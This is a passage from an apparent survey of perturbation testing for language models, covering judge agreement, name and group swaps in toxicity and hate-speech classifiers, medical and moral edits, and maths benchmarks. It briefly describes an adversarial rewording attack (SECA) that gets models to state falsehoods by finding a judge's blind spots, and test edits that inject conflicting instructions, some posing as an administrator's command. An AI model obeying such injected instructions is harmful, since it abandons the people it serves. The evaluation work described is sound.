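Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each accept 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, which is only moderate.

The judges do worse on edits designed to fool a model. *SECA* (2025) describes an attack that rewords prompts to make language models produce false statements, and uses another language model as a judge to check that the meaning stays the same. The judge accepted every pair that either of two human annotators considered equivalent. But one annotator considered only 77% of the accepted pairs equivalent, and the other only 68%. An attack that searches for rewordings the judge will accept can find the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's.

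Some of the disagreement comes from the question itself. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a judge model with two people on 150 examples. Kappa was 0.680 between the judge and one person, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was too low in all three comparisons to settle individual cases.

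High overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and focuses on those whose intended label people reject. A language model used to validate the pairs may agree with the intended label more often than people do, and the benchmark will then keep labels that people dispute.

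A judge's approval may be weak evidence that an edit preserves meaning, as the service *perturber* (Tran, 2026) shows. It has a catalogue of 68 edits, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, that a tester can apply one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B judged 313 pairs made from only six inputs. It rated the meaning as unchanged in all the pairs with changed formatting, normalised punctuation or added padding, and in 74% of those with word-level edits. The average share rated unchanged was 67% for edits that the catalogue classes as meaning-preserving and 15% for those it classes as altering the content. Tran also measured how much of the text each edit changed, to rule out that the judge was approving texts because they were nearly identical.

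The judge can evidently tell the two classes apart, but it seems to make errors in both directions. Tran explains the low scores for character-level edits by noting that people can still read the text. If they can, the judge was wrong to reject those pairs. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The published example is cut short, but a question starting this way is unlikely to ask for the capital's name. Tran reports no comparison with human judgements and says the scores are not a validated ranking of the edits.

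A judge model needs its own invariance and directional tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates both for models that grade responses. It paraphrases a response, which should leave the grade unchanged, and rewrites it to violate the grading rules, which should change the grade. For a judge that decides whether two texts mean the same thing, the directional tests should include subtle changes as well as obvious ones. Two sentences on unrelated subjects provide only a basic check. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" tests whether the judge detects a single word that alters the meaning.

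## Should swapping a name or a social group leave the output unchanged?

When an edit changes a person's name or a social group, the meaning of the sentence doesn't always determine the expected behaviour. The tester also has to decide which differences between people a model should take into account.

### The case for equal scores

"I hate Rihanna" and "I hate Justin Timberlake" express the same feeling about two singers. A toxicity model, which scores comments from 0 to 1 for how abusive they are, gave the first sentence 0.69 and the second 0.90. A website that deleted everything above 0.8 would have removed only the comment about Timberlake. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), who report these scores in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, argue that a model for general use should ideally ignore whose name appears. If a name often occurs in hostile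 comments in the training data, the model may learn to treat the name as a sign of hostility. Moderation based on such a model would censor some writers more than others and give some readers less protection from abuse.

To measure how much a name changes a model's score, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four sources, including Reddit and politicians' Facebook pages. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. The gap between the highest and lowest score for the same comment averaged 0.10–0.12 for toxicity and 0.36–0.42 for sentiment, which was scored from −1 to 1. These figures compare the two most extreme names, so a typical swap had a smaller effect. The standard deviation across names was about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07–0.08 for sentiment.

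Small changes in score can still change a label. If A is the set of comments that the model labels toxic with the pronoun, and B is the set that it labels toxic with a given name, the distance between the two sets is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the model labels 100 comments toxic when they contain the pronoun. When the name replaces the pronoun, 10 of them lose the label and 5 others gain it. The two sets of toxic comments then share 90 out of 105 comments, so the distance is 1 − 90/105 ≈ 0.14. The measured distances were between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score above which a comment counted as toxic.

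Some of this may not be bias. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, but argue that average effects over many varied comments still indicate bias. That is reasonable for ordinary names, but they chose controversial people, whose names are more likely to carry relevant information. They also suggest averaging a comment's scores over many names, which would make the output more stable but would give the Hitler and Gandhi sentences the same score.

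### Tests with social groups

Words for social groups can affect scores in the same way. *Automated Ableism* (2023) reports that adding certain terms for people with disabilities lowered a sentence's sentiment score by 0.25 in VADER and 0.21 in TextBlob, two sentiment analysis tools.

CheckList uses the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}" to generate sentences like "I am a black woman", which the commercial sentiment services correctly labelled neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT always labelled the sentence negative when the first slot contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian". It labelled the sentence positive for "Asian" and "straight", among others. BERT had no neutral label, which helps explain its errors but not why they differed by group.

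In another test, a reading-comprehension version of BERT was given passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who was a doctor. It wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases where the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2% of cases where the man was. The pattern reversed with "secretary", where it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

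Swapping John and Mary in this test should change the output, because the correct answer is now the other name, but the error rate should stay the same. A test of equal treatment therefore doesn't always require identical outputs.

### When a swap changes whether a sentence is abusive

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, start from a clear case for invariance. Their toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. A likely reason is that words such as "gay" occur relatively often in toxic training comments. Garg and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair if

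|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every version x′ with a different identity word, where f is the predicted probability of toxicity and ε is the permitted difference.

They also describe asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs for which this requirement is wrong. "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", because people use "gay" as an insult on internet forums but not "straight". A comment can also rely on a stereotype about one group that doesn't exist for another. Requiring equal scores in such cases could leave the more vulnerable group with less protection.

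It is hard to exclude all these pairs automatically. Garg and colleagues expected them to be rarer among comments that people had labelled non-toxic, since a harmless remark about one group is usually harmless about another. But a non-toxic comment about "black power", for example, is more likely to become toxic if it refers to "white power" instead.

### What happens when training enforces equal scores

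Garg and colleagues compared three ways to make a toxicity model more even-handed. "Blindness" replaces every identity word on a list with the same special token. The second method adds training examples with swapped identity words and the original label. The third adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary loss, y is the gold label, g is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability, and E is the average over swapped versions. A larger λ puts more weight on equal scores.

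The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity between short comments and their swapped versions, for the 35 identity terms used in training. The last two columns give the scores for two example sentences.

| Method | Difference, non-toxic comments | Difference, toxic comments | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
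| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Added examples | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness made the two example scores equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model now classified both harmless sentences as toxic. The penalty worked much better on these sentences, giving both low scores.

Blindness also worked only for words on the list. It gave "Some people are Muslim" a score of 0.61 but "Some people are Christian" only 0.16, because "Christian" was one of the 12 terms left out of training. Across those terms, blindness left an average difference of 0.090 for non-toxic comments, compared with 0.091 after ordinary training. The strongest penalty reduced it only to 0.076.

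The models' overall ability to rank toxic comments above non-toxic ones hardly changed, but the ones with more equal scores missed more toxic comments that mentioned a group. With λ = 5, the model missed 83 that the original model had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric cases. It also caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric. The 27 cases are evidence that equal scores can harm the people a toxicity model should protect. But they are only about a third of the newly missed comments, so the penalty must also have weakened the model's predictions in other ways.

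Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. With λ = 1, the difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned very similar internal representations for the identity words, so it treated them almost alike in toxic comments too. Synonym training can cause the same kind of over-stability.

### Paired cases in hate speech

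Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a challenge set of 3,728 short texts, to test hate speech detectors. They chose its 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts. The other 11 contain texts that differ only slightly from hateful ones but are either harmless or abusive in ways that fall outside the definition of hate speech. For example, one change turns "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants".

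HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Many of the texts come from templates filled in with one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Replacing one of these groups with another leaves the gold label unchanged.

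Replacing a protected group with an unprotected one can change the label. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful, but the same sentence about immigrants would be hateful. A website that bans all violent threats would want to remove both, so the expected behaviour depends on whether the task is to find hate speech or any kind of abuse.

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They also tested two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on 421 test cases for each group. The cases are the same for every group except for the group they mention.

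| Group | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

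The first BERT model misclassified texts about women roughly twice as often as texts about the other groups. The second was worst on texts about disabled people. Since the two models have the same architecture, the difference probably comes from their training data.

SiftNinja treated the groups fairly evenly, but only because it labelled almost everything non-hateful. It recognised 9.0% of the hateful texts. Perspective was more accurate and more even, but it got only 3.8% right on negated hate such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Comparing groups can't reveal an error that a model makes equally often for all of them.

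Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because people from a targeted group may use such words for themselves without hostility. HateCheck labels its examples of this as non-hateful, and the four models got only 18.5–39.5% of them right. A reader who doesn't know who is speaking may be unable to label a similar text with confidence. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

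Röttger and colleagues also left out jokes, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the reader's values. For 99.4% of the texts they wrote, at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. This agreement makes a model's errors on HateCheck easy to interpret, but it is high partly because the set leaves out disputed cases.

### Questions where the groups should differ

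Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has relied too much on equal treatment. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as rewarding models that ignore differences between groups. Their own eight benchmarks each have 1,000 questions where the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should be treated the same.

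Four benchmarks are descriptive, which means that the answers rest on facts such as laws or employment statistics. The other four are normative and depend on a stated value. These are simplified examples from three of the eight:

| Basis of the answer | Groups differ | Groups don't differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: records of religious discrimination | In 2014, could Catholics or Protestants more reasonably claim asylum because of persecution in Mexico? Protestants. | The same question about Christians and Buddhists in Cambodia. Neither. |
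| Value: hiring should correct for past discrimination | Should there be more effort to recruit black or white Americans as management analysts? Black Americans. | The same question about travel ticket agents. Neither. |
| Value: profiting from a less powerful group's culture is harmful | Should a Lakota or a white American avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize? The white American. | The same question about a tiara. Neither. |

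Even the factual questions depend on conventions. For the asylum questions, a religious group counts as having a reasonable claim if a database records at least two forms of severe government discrimination against it. This is a usable rule for a test, but a court would consider more evidence.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of "different" questions on which the model chooses the correct group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. If A is the number of correct choices on the "different" questions and D + E is the number of times the model wrongly singles out either group on the "same" questions, the two scores are

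difference awareness = A / 1,000
contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Suppose a model chooses the correct group on 600 of 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly singles out a group on 200 "same" questions. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. Random guessing would give one third on both. A model that always answers that the groups are the same has a difference awareness of 0, although it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of "same" questions.

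Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had almost perfect scores on two older fairness benchmarks, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test, were better at telling the two kinds of question apart (contextual awareness), but not at finding all the cases where a difference mattered (difference awareness).

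Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness. One model correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation, but when told to be unbiased, it said that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions, but also led the models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

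The factual benchmarks are the strongest evidence against a general rule of invariance, because denying a real difference is a factual error. The normative results are harder to interpret because the example questions don't specify which values to apply. Someone who opposes preferential recruitment would understand the question and still answer differently. Wang and colleagues accept that people may prefer other values and advise against averaging the eight scores.

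### Edits to medical messages

In medicine, whether a swap should change the output depends on the complaint. Changing "he" to "she" in a message about a sprained wrist should rarely affect the advice. If the message is about severe abdominal pain, the advice may need to change because pregnancy can cause complications that need urgent care.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and language models respond when a patient's description is edited to change gender, writing style or format. The gender edits are used in cases where gender should not affect the decision. For each case, the clinicians and models judge whether the patient can manage at home, should see a clinician or needs further resources, such as tests.

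Some edits to a text's form may also change its content. *The MedPerturb Dataset* warns that changes of format can hide or play down clinical information. When a language model summarised a case, the clinicians' decisions shifted but the models' did not, so the models would look more reliable on an invariance test. If the summary omitted an important symptom, however, the clinicians may have been right to change their decisions, and the models may have been over-stable. If it omitted nothing important, the clinicians reacted to an irrelevant change.

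Agreement with clinicians alone can't settle this. Gender is linked to unequal treatment in human medical care, so a model that matches clinicians after a gender swap may be repeating their bias. The tester needs a judgement about the facts of each case, made before anyone sees the two sets of decisions.

The expected behaviour for some common edits might look like this:

| Edit to a patient's message | Could the advice properly change? |
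|---|---|
| Change the gender in a message about a sprained wrist | Rarely |
| Change the gender in a message about abdominal pain | Yes, if it adds or removes a possible cause |
| Add a few readable typos | No |
| Change "I have chest pain" to "I may have slight chest pain" | Perhaps, because the reported symptom is milder and less certain |
| Leave out when the pain began | Yes, although asking for the missing information may be better |
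| Add "My neighbour is sure it's nothing" | Hardly, because the neighbour's confidence is weak evidence |

The last two rows correspond to edits in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025). GPT-4o was stable when information was missing but became less accurate when the prompt included someone else's firmly stated opinion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was sensitive to both the tone of an opinion and the expertise of its source. A firm tone shouldn't affect the answer much, but it can be reasonable to trust a specialist's opinion more than a neighbour's. An invariance test that changed both at once wouldn't show whether a different answer was an error or a reasonable response.

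### Moral sensitivity without agreed answers

Even when people disagree about the right answer to a moral question, a tester can check whether irrelevant additions affect a model's reasoning. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral dilemmas, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each case.

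They then added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an earlier conversation on another subject. None of these edits swaps a person's name or social group, so MORPH-1K provides little direct evidence about fairness between groups. It does show what an invariance test can measure when there is no gold label.

Kilov and colleagues turned the lists into vectors and measured their cosine similarity before and after each edit. To see what counts as low, they also compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated dilemmas. The average similarity of these answers was the model's invariance floor, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across the eight models, with an average of 0.61.

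On the edited dilemmas, the models averaged 0.80–0.86, well above their floors. The edits often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists remained similar in content. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model included as a check, scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

The floor is a low standard, because an answer only has to resemble the original more than an answer about an unrelated dilemma would. Suppose a model lists ten features, and after the edit nine still have matches with a similarity of 0.9. If the tenth, which decides the case, has disappeared and its best match scores 0.6, the average is still 0.87. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure misses.

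Kilov and colleagues also warn that a model with generic answers would look perfectly invariant. For example, it could list "fairness, honesty and possible harm" for every dilemma, whatever the details. Comparing each score with the model's own floor helps to expose the extreme case, because identical answers to unrelated dilemmas would make the floor as high as the score. The eight models had much lower floors, so their answers were not completely generic. But answers can be specific to each dilemma and still miss what matters most, so Kilov and colleagues recommend occasionally checking the quality of the original answers.

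### What to write down before a swap test

An invariance test can show that a model treats groups differently where the group is irrelevant. It cannot show whether the model recognises relevant differences between groups, but tests like those of Wang and colleagues can. However, when the expected difference depends on a disputed value, failing such a test shows only that the model's output departed from that value.

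Besides the general procedure for choosing an expected behaviour, a tester who swaps names or groups should therefore record:

1. The exact task. "Find hate speech" and "find abusive language" require different labels for a threat against capitalists.
2. Which names or groups may replace each other, and in which contexts. The list should exclude comparisons to famous people and phrases that are insulting only for one group.
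3. Any facts that make a group relevant, with their date and place. The legal questions in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, for example, reflect US law at the end of 2024.
4. Any values behind the expected answers, stated so that someone who disagrees can leave those items out. If the model is supposed to apply these values, its instructions should include them.
5. What has to be equal. It could be the score, the label or the error rate, as in the question about John and Mary.
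6. What the model knows about the speaker. If a reclaimed slur is harmless only when a member of the group uses it, the input has to make the speaker's membership clear.
7. A matching set of cases where the output should change. For a toxicity model, these could include pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", if the written policy treats only the first as an insult.

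## What should happen when a maths problem is altered?

A school maths problem usually has one correct answer, and for many kinds of edit a program can compute the new answer. There is therefore much less doubt about the expected behaviour than in tests of sentiment or social bias, though some remains.

### One problem, four edits

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If he picks x on Friday and y on Saturday, the answer is 3x + y. The next table shows four kinds of edit to this problem, with two versions of the last.

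| Edit | Example | Method | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | "Oliver" becomes "Amina" | Same | 190 |
| New numbers | 44 becomes 30, and 58 becomes 41 | Same | 3 × 30 + 41 = 131 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | Same | 190 |
| New structure: old method fails | On Sunday he picks half of his total for the three days | Different | 204 |
| New structure: no answer | "44 kiwis" becomes "some kiwis" | None gives a number | Friday's number is missing |

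An invariance test suits the new name and the irrelevant clause. A directional test with a stated answer suits new numbers, because the model should keep its method but change its result. If Sunday's kiwis are half of the total, the 102 from Friday and Saturday are the other half, so the correct answer is 204, but a model that still doubles Friday's number will answer 190.

When Friday's number is missing, the model should point this out. It could also correctly answer "3x + 58, where x is Friday's number", but a program that only looks for a number would mark this wrong.

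### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic* to test whether language models could solve school problems or only imitate familiar solutions. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000, and replaced the names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a permitted range and sometimes a condition, for example that a division must leave no remainder. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems with computed answers. People reviewed ten versions of each template and later rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

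For a second set, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer, such as the one about small kiwis. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
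| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

New names alone had little effect on the average accuracy of these models, all from 2024, while new numbers lowered it more. Accuracy also varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably reproducing solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

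They also added clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the answer becomes $24, and a further 25% discount reduces it to $18. With two such clauses, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview's was 94.0%. A program can compute the new answer here too, but the problem now has more steps, so a drop in accuracy may only reflect the added difficulty.

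### Chance and harder arithmetic

The drops in score on problems with new names and numbers were often small enough to be due to chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reanalysed the published scores. Considered separately, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference between the original and altered problems, while three did significantly worse on the altered ones and one did significantly better. The reanalysis also found weak evidence of a general decline across sets of seven largely unrelated models.

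The uncertainty is so large because there are only 100 original problems. Gemma 2 9B solved 87 of them. If they are a random sample, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 79–92%, which just includes its 79.1% accuracy on the altered problems. Using 5,000 altered problems makes the 79.1% figure more precise, but it doesn't narrow the interval for the originals.

The altered problems may also require harder arithmetic. In one template, the original problem had 14 bouncy balls, but the altered versions could have 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more realistic ones. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template isn't enough to tell how much of that drop was due to arithmetic.

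Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and took into account that some templates are harder than others. If p is the probability of a correct answer, their basic model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

Here V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, u is the difficulty of the template and b is the effect of the alteration. This effect was significant for eight of the 20 models. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

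They then added a measure of number size, the sum of log₁₀ n over all whole numbers n written as digits. For the kiwi problem, this is log₁₀ 44 + log₁₀ 58 ≈ 3.4, and it would be about 5.4 if both numbers were ten times as large. GSM-Symbolic's numbers were larger overall than those in the original problems. After this adjustment, the effect of the alteration was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers may explain the effect in these cases, or the adjustment may only have made the estimate of the effect less precise.

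When the models wrote a short program for a computer to run, they had to set up the calculation but not carry it out. Phi-2 did significantly worse on the altered problems when it answered in ordinary language, but not when it wrote programs. This suggests that it often chose the right steps but made arithmetic mistakes.

Mirzadeh and colleagues doubt that arithmetic explains much of the decline. When they checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 8 points, so arithmetic accounts for only part of the drop. Chance could account for much of the rest.

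Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think a model that understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so its answers should hardly vary between versions. Gemma 2 9B's answers varied more than this.

This is a good argument for counting changed answers problem by problem, as a contrast set does. If a model solves a problem about Oliver and fails the same problem about Amina, it has made an error, whatever its average score. But the claim that average accuracy fell still needs a significance test, and for most of the models the evidence was too weak.

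### When is a clause irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in performance on GSM-NoOp for all 25 models, so chance can't explain the results. The question is whether the added clauses were really irrelevant.

The kiwi clause clearly shouldn't change the answer, because small kiwis are still kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Another problem gives the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, since last year's prices don't matter. o1-preview wrongly took off 10% and answered $261.90, but the word "assuming" suggests that the solver should use the information.

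A third problem is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A donation doesn't change what the items cost, so the answer is $60. The models o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered $39. A reader could reasonably suspect that the question was about the food the buyers keep, because otherwise the condition has no purpose.

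*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection. GSM-NoOp had not been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117. Across all 945 problems, accuracy fell by about as much as originally reported. On the 117 accepted problems, accuracy fell by 0–2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of these drops differed significantly from zero.

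The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the post used a version from August 2024. Its drop can't have disappeared because the model was newer, so the choice of clauses must be the reason. The results for the Claude models also suggest that, by early 2026, capable models rarely had trouble with clauses that were clearly irrelevant.

However, the filter may have been too strict. It rejected a clause that corrects the number of points a basketball player scored, which is obviously relevant, but it also rejected one saying that an item was on sale for €12 last month, which a careful reader would normally ignore. A clause that misleads language models may also seem ambiguous to the language model that checks it, so the filter could have removed some of the best test items. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, and the two judges agreed poorly (κ = 0.32), with one accepting 12% of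 the clauses and the other 36%. The drops were not significant with either judge's selection, but a test with only 117 problems could miss a drop of a few points.

Ambiguity also doesn't fully explain the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two models eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause, which showed them that such clauses should be ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A person who was only unsure about the convention would probably have learned it from the examples, although small models from 2024 may have been poor at learning from examples in general.

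### When the old method fails

Changing the numbers in a problem can't show whether a model knows when a method applies, because the same method still works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems from the MATH collection. A simple perturbation can still be solved by the original method, but a hard perturbation makes that method fail. Both are small edits to the text that change the answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised answer.

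Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the edits, and another annotator checked each answer. Huang and colleagues then tested 18 models without letting them run programs, since a brute-force search could have solved many of the problems. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
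| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Huang and colleagues published these scores in February 2025, so they don't show how current models perform. Most models scored only slightly lower on the simple versions than on the originals, but MetaMath 13B was one of a few exceptions. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple versions. It had probably memorised many of the training problems.

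Every model did worse on the hard versions. The models may have been applying old methods, but the annotators also deliberately made these problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial, so a model may fail because it lacks the necessary skill. The models' errors are better evidence of whether they were applying old methods than their lower scores are.

In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore still be neighbours, with the second speaker in the middle. This is true of 2 of the 6 possible orders, so the probability is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some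 of the others, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

This is over-stability, because the model keeps its method even though the edit has made it wrong. It is harder to detect here than in a classifier, since a model can keep the old method and still give a new answer. If the table had twelve seats instead of ten, the old method would give 12/220 = 3/55, which differs from 1/12 but is still wrong. Huang and colleagues found that, for most models, fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard versions matched the original problem's answer. A test that only required the answer to change would therefore miss most errors. A tester has to check the answer against the correct one, and also read the solution to see why it is wrong.

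Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each model on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The samples are very small, so o1-mini's 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true share of 22–61%.

Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped nearly all the models with the simple versions, where they could copy the method. On the hard versions, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, so most models gained less than 5 points. The original solution may have misled the models when their answers became wrong, although any change to the prompt would probably have altered some answers.

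### Seven families of edits

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) applies seven families of edits, each at five levels, to the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Six should leave the answer unchanged: paraphrases, typos, layout changes, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse to give a number or explain what is wrong.

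A language model generated 5,673 edited problems, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of them (79%). The checks varied by family and included whether the important numbers were intact, whether the new text still entailed the original, and whether an added sentence was irrelevant. For the seventh family, a judge model had to confirm that the problem had no answer.

For five of the families, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed:

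1 − 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Measuring the edit this way prevents a weak edit from counting as strong just because the generator was asked for a strong one. But it measures an edit's size, not its difficulty, so a long, harmless paragraph can get a higher level than a short, misleading clause. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on the wording, which ranges from a mild "perhaps" to a supposed command from an administrator.

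Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems. For example, o4-mini solved 98% of the unedited problems, so its limit is 0.8 × 98% = 78.4%. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below its limit on the first five families. GPT-4o mini fell below its limit with irrelevant sentences and extra background, and Phi-4 mini did with typos. All four models fell below their limits with conflicting instructions. These were not the leading models of August 2026, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

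If the text added to a maths problem tells the model to ignore part of the problem, the original answer is correct only if the model should disregard that instruction. Arithmetic can't determine whether it should, so the test needs a written policy on whose instructions the model should follow.

### Problems without an answer

Golsefid's five levels of unanswerable problems are different types, not degrees of severity. The next table shows the range of the four models' average scores for recognising each type, where 1 is perfect. The examples adapt the kiwi problem and are not from the study.

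| Type | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Oliver picks "some kiwis" on Friday | 0.92–0.95 |
| Fabricated evidence | Friday's number is in a report that doesn't exist | 0.78–0.90 |
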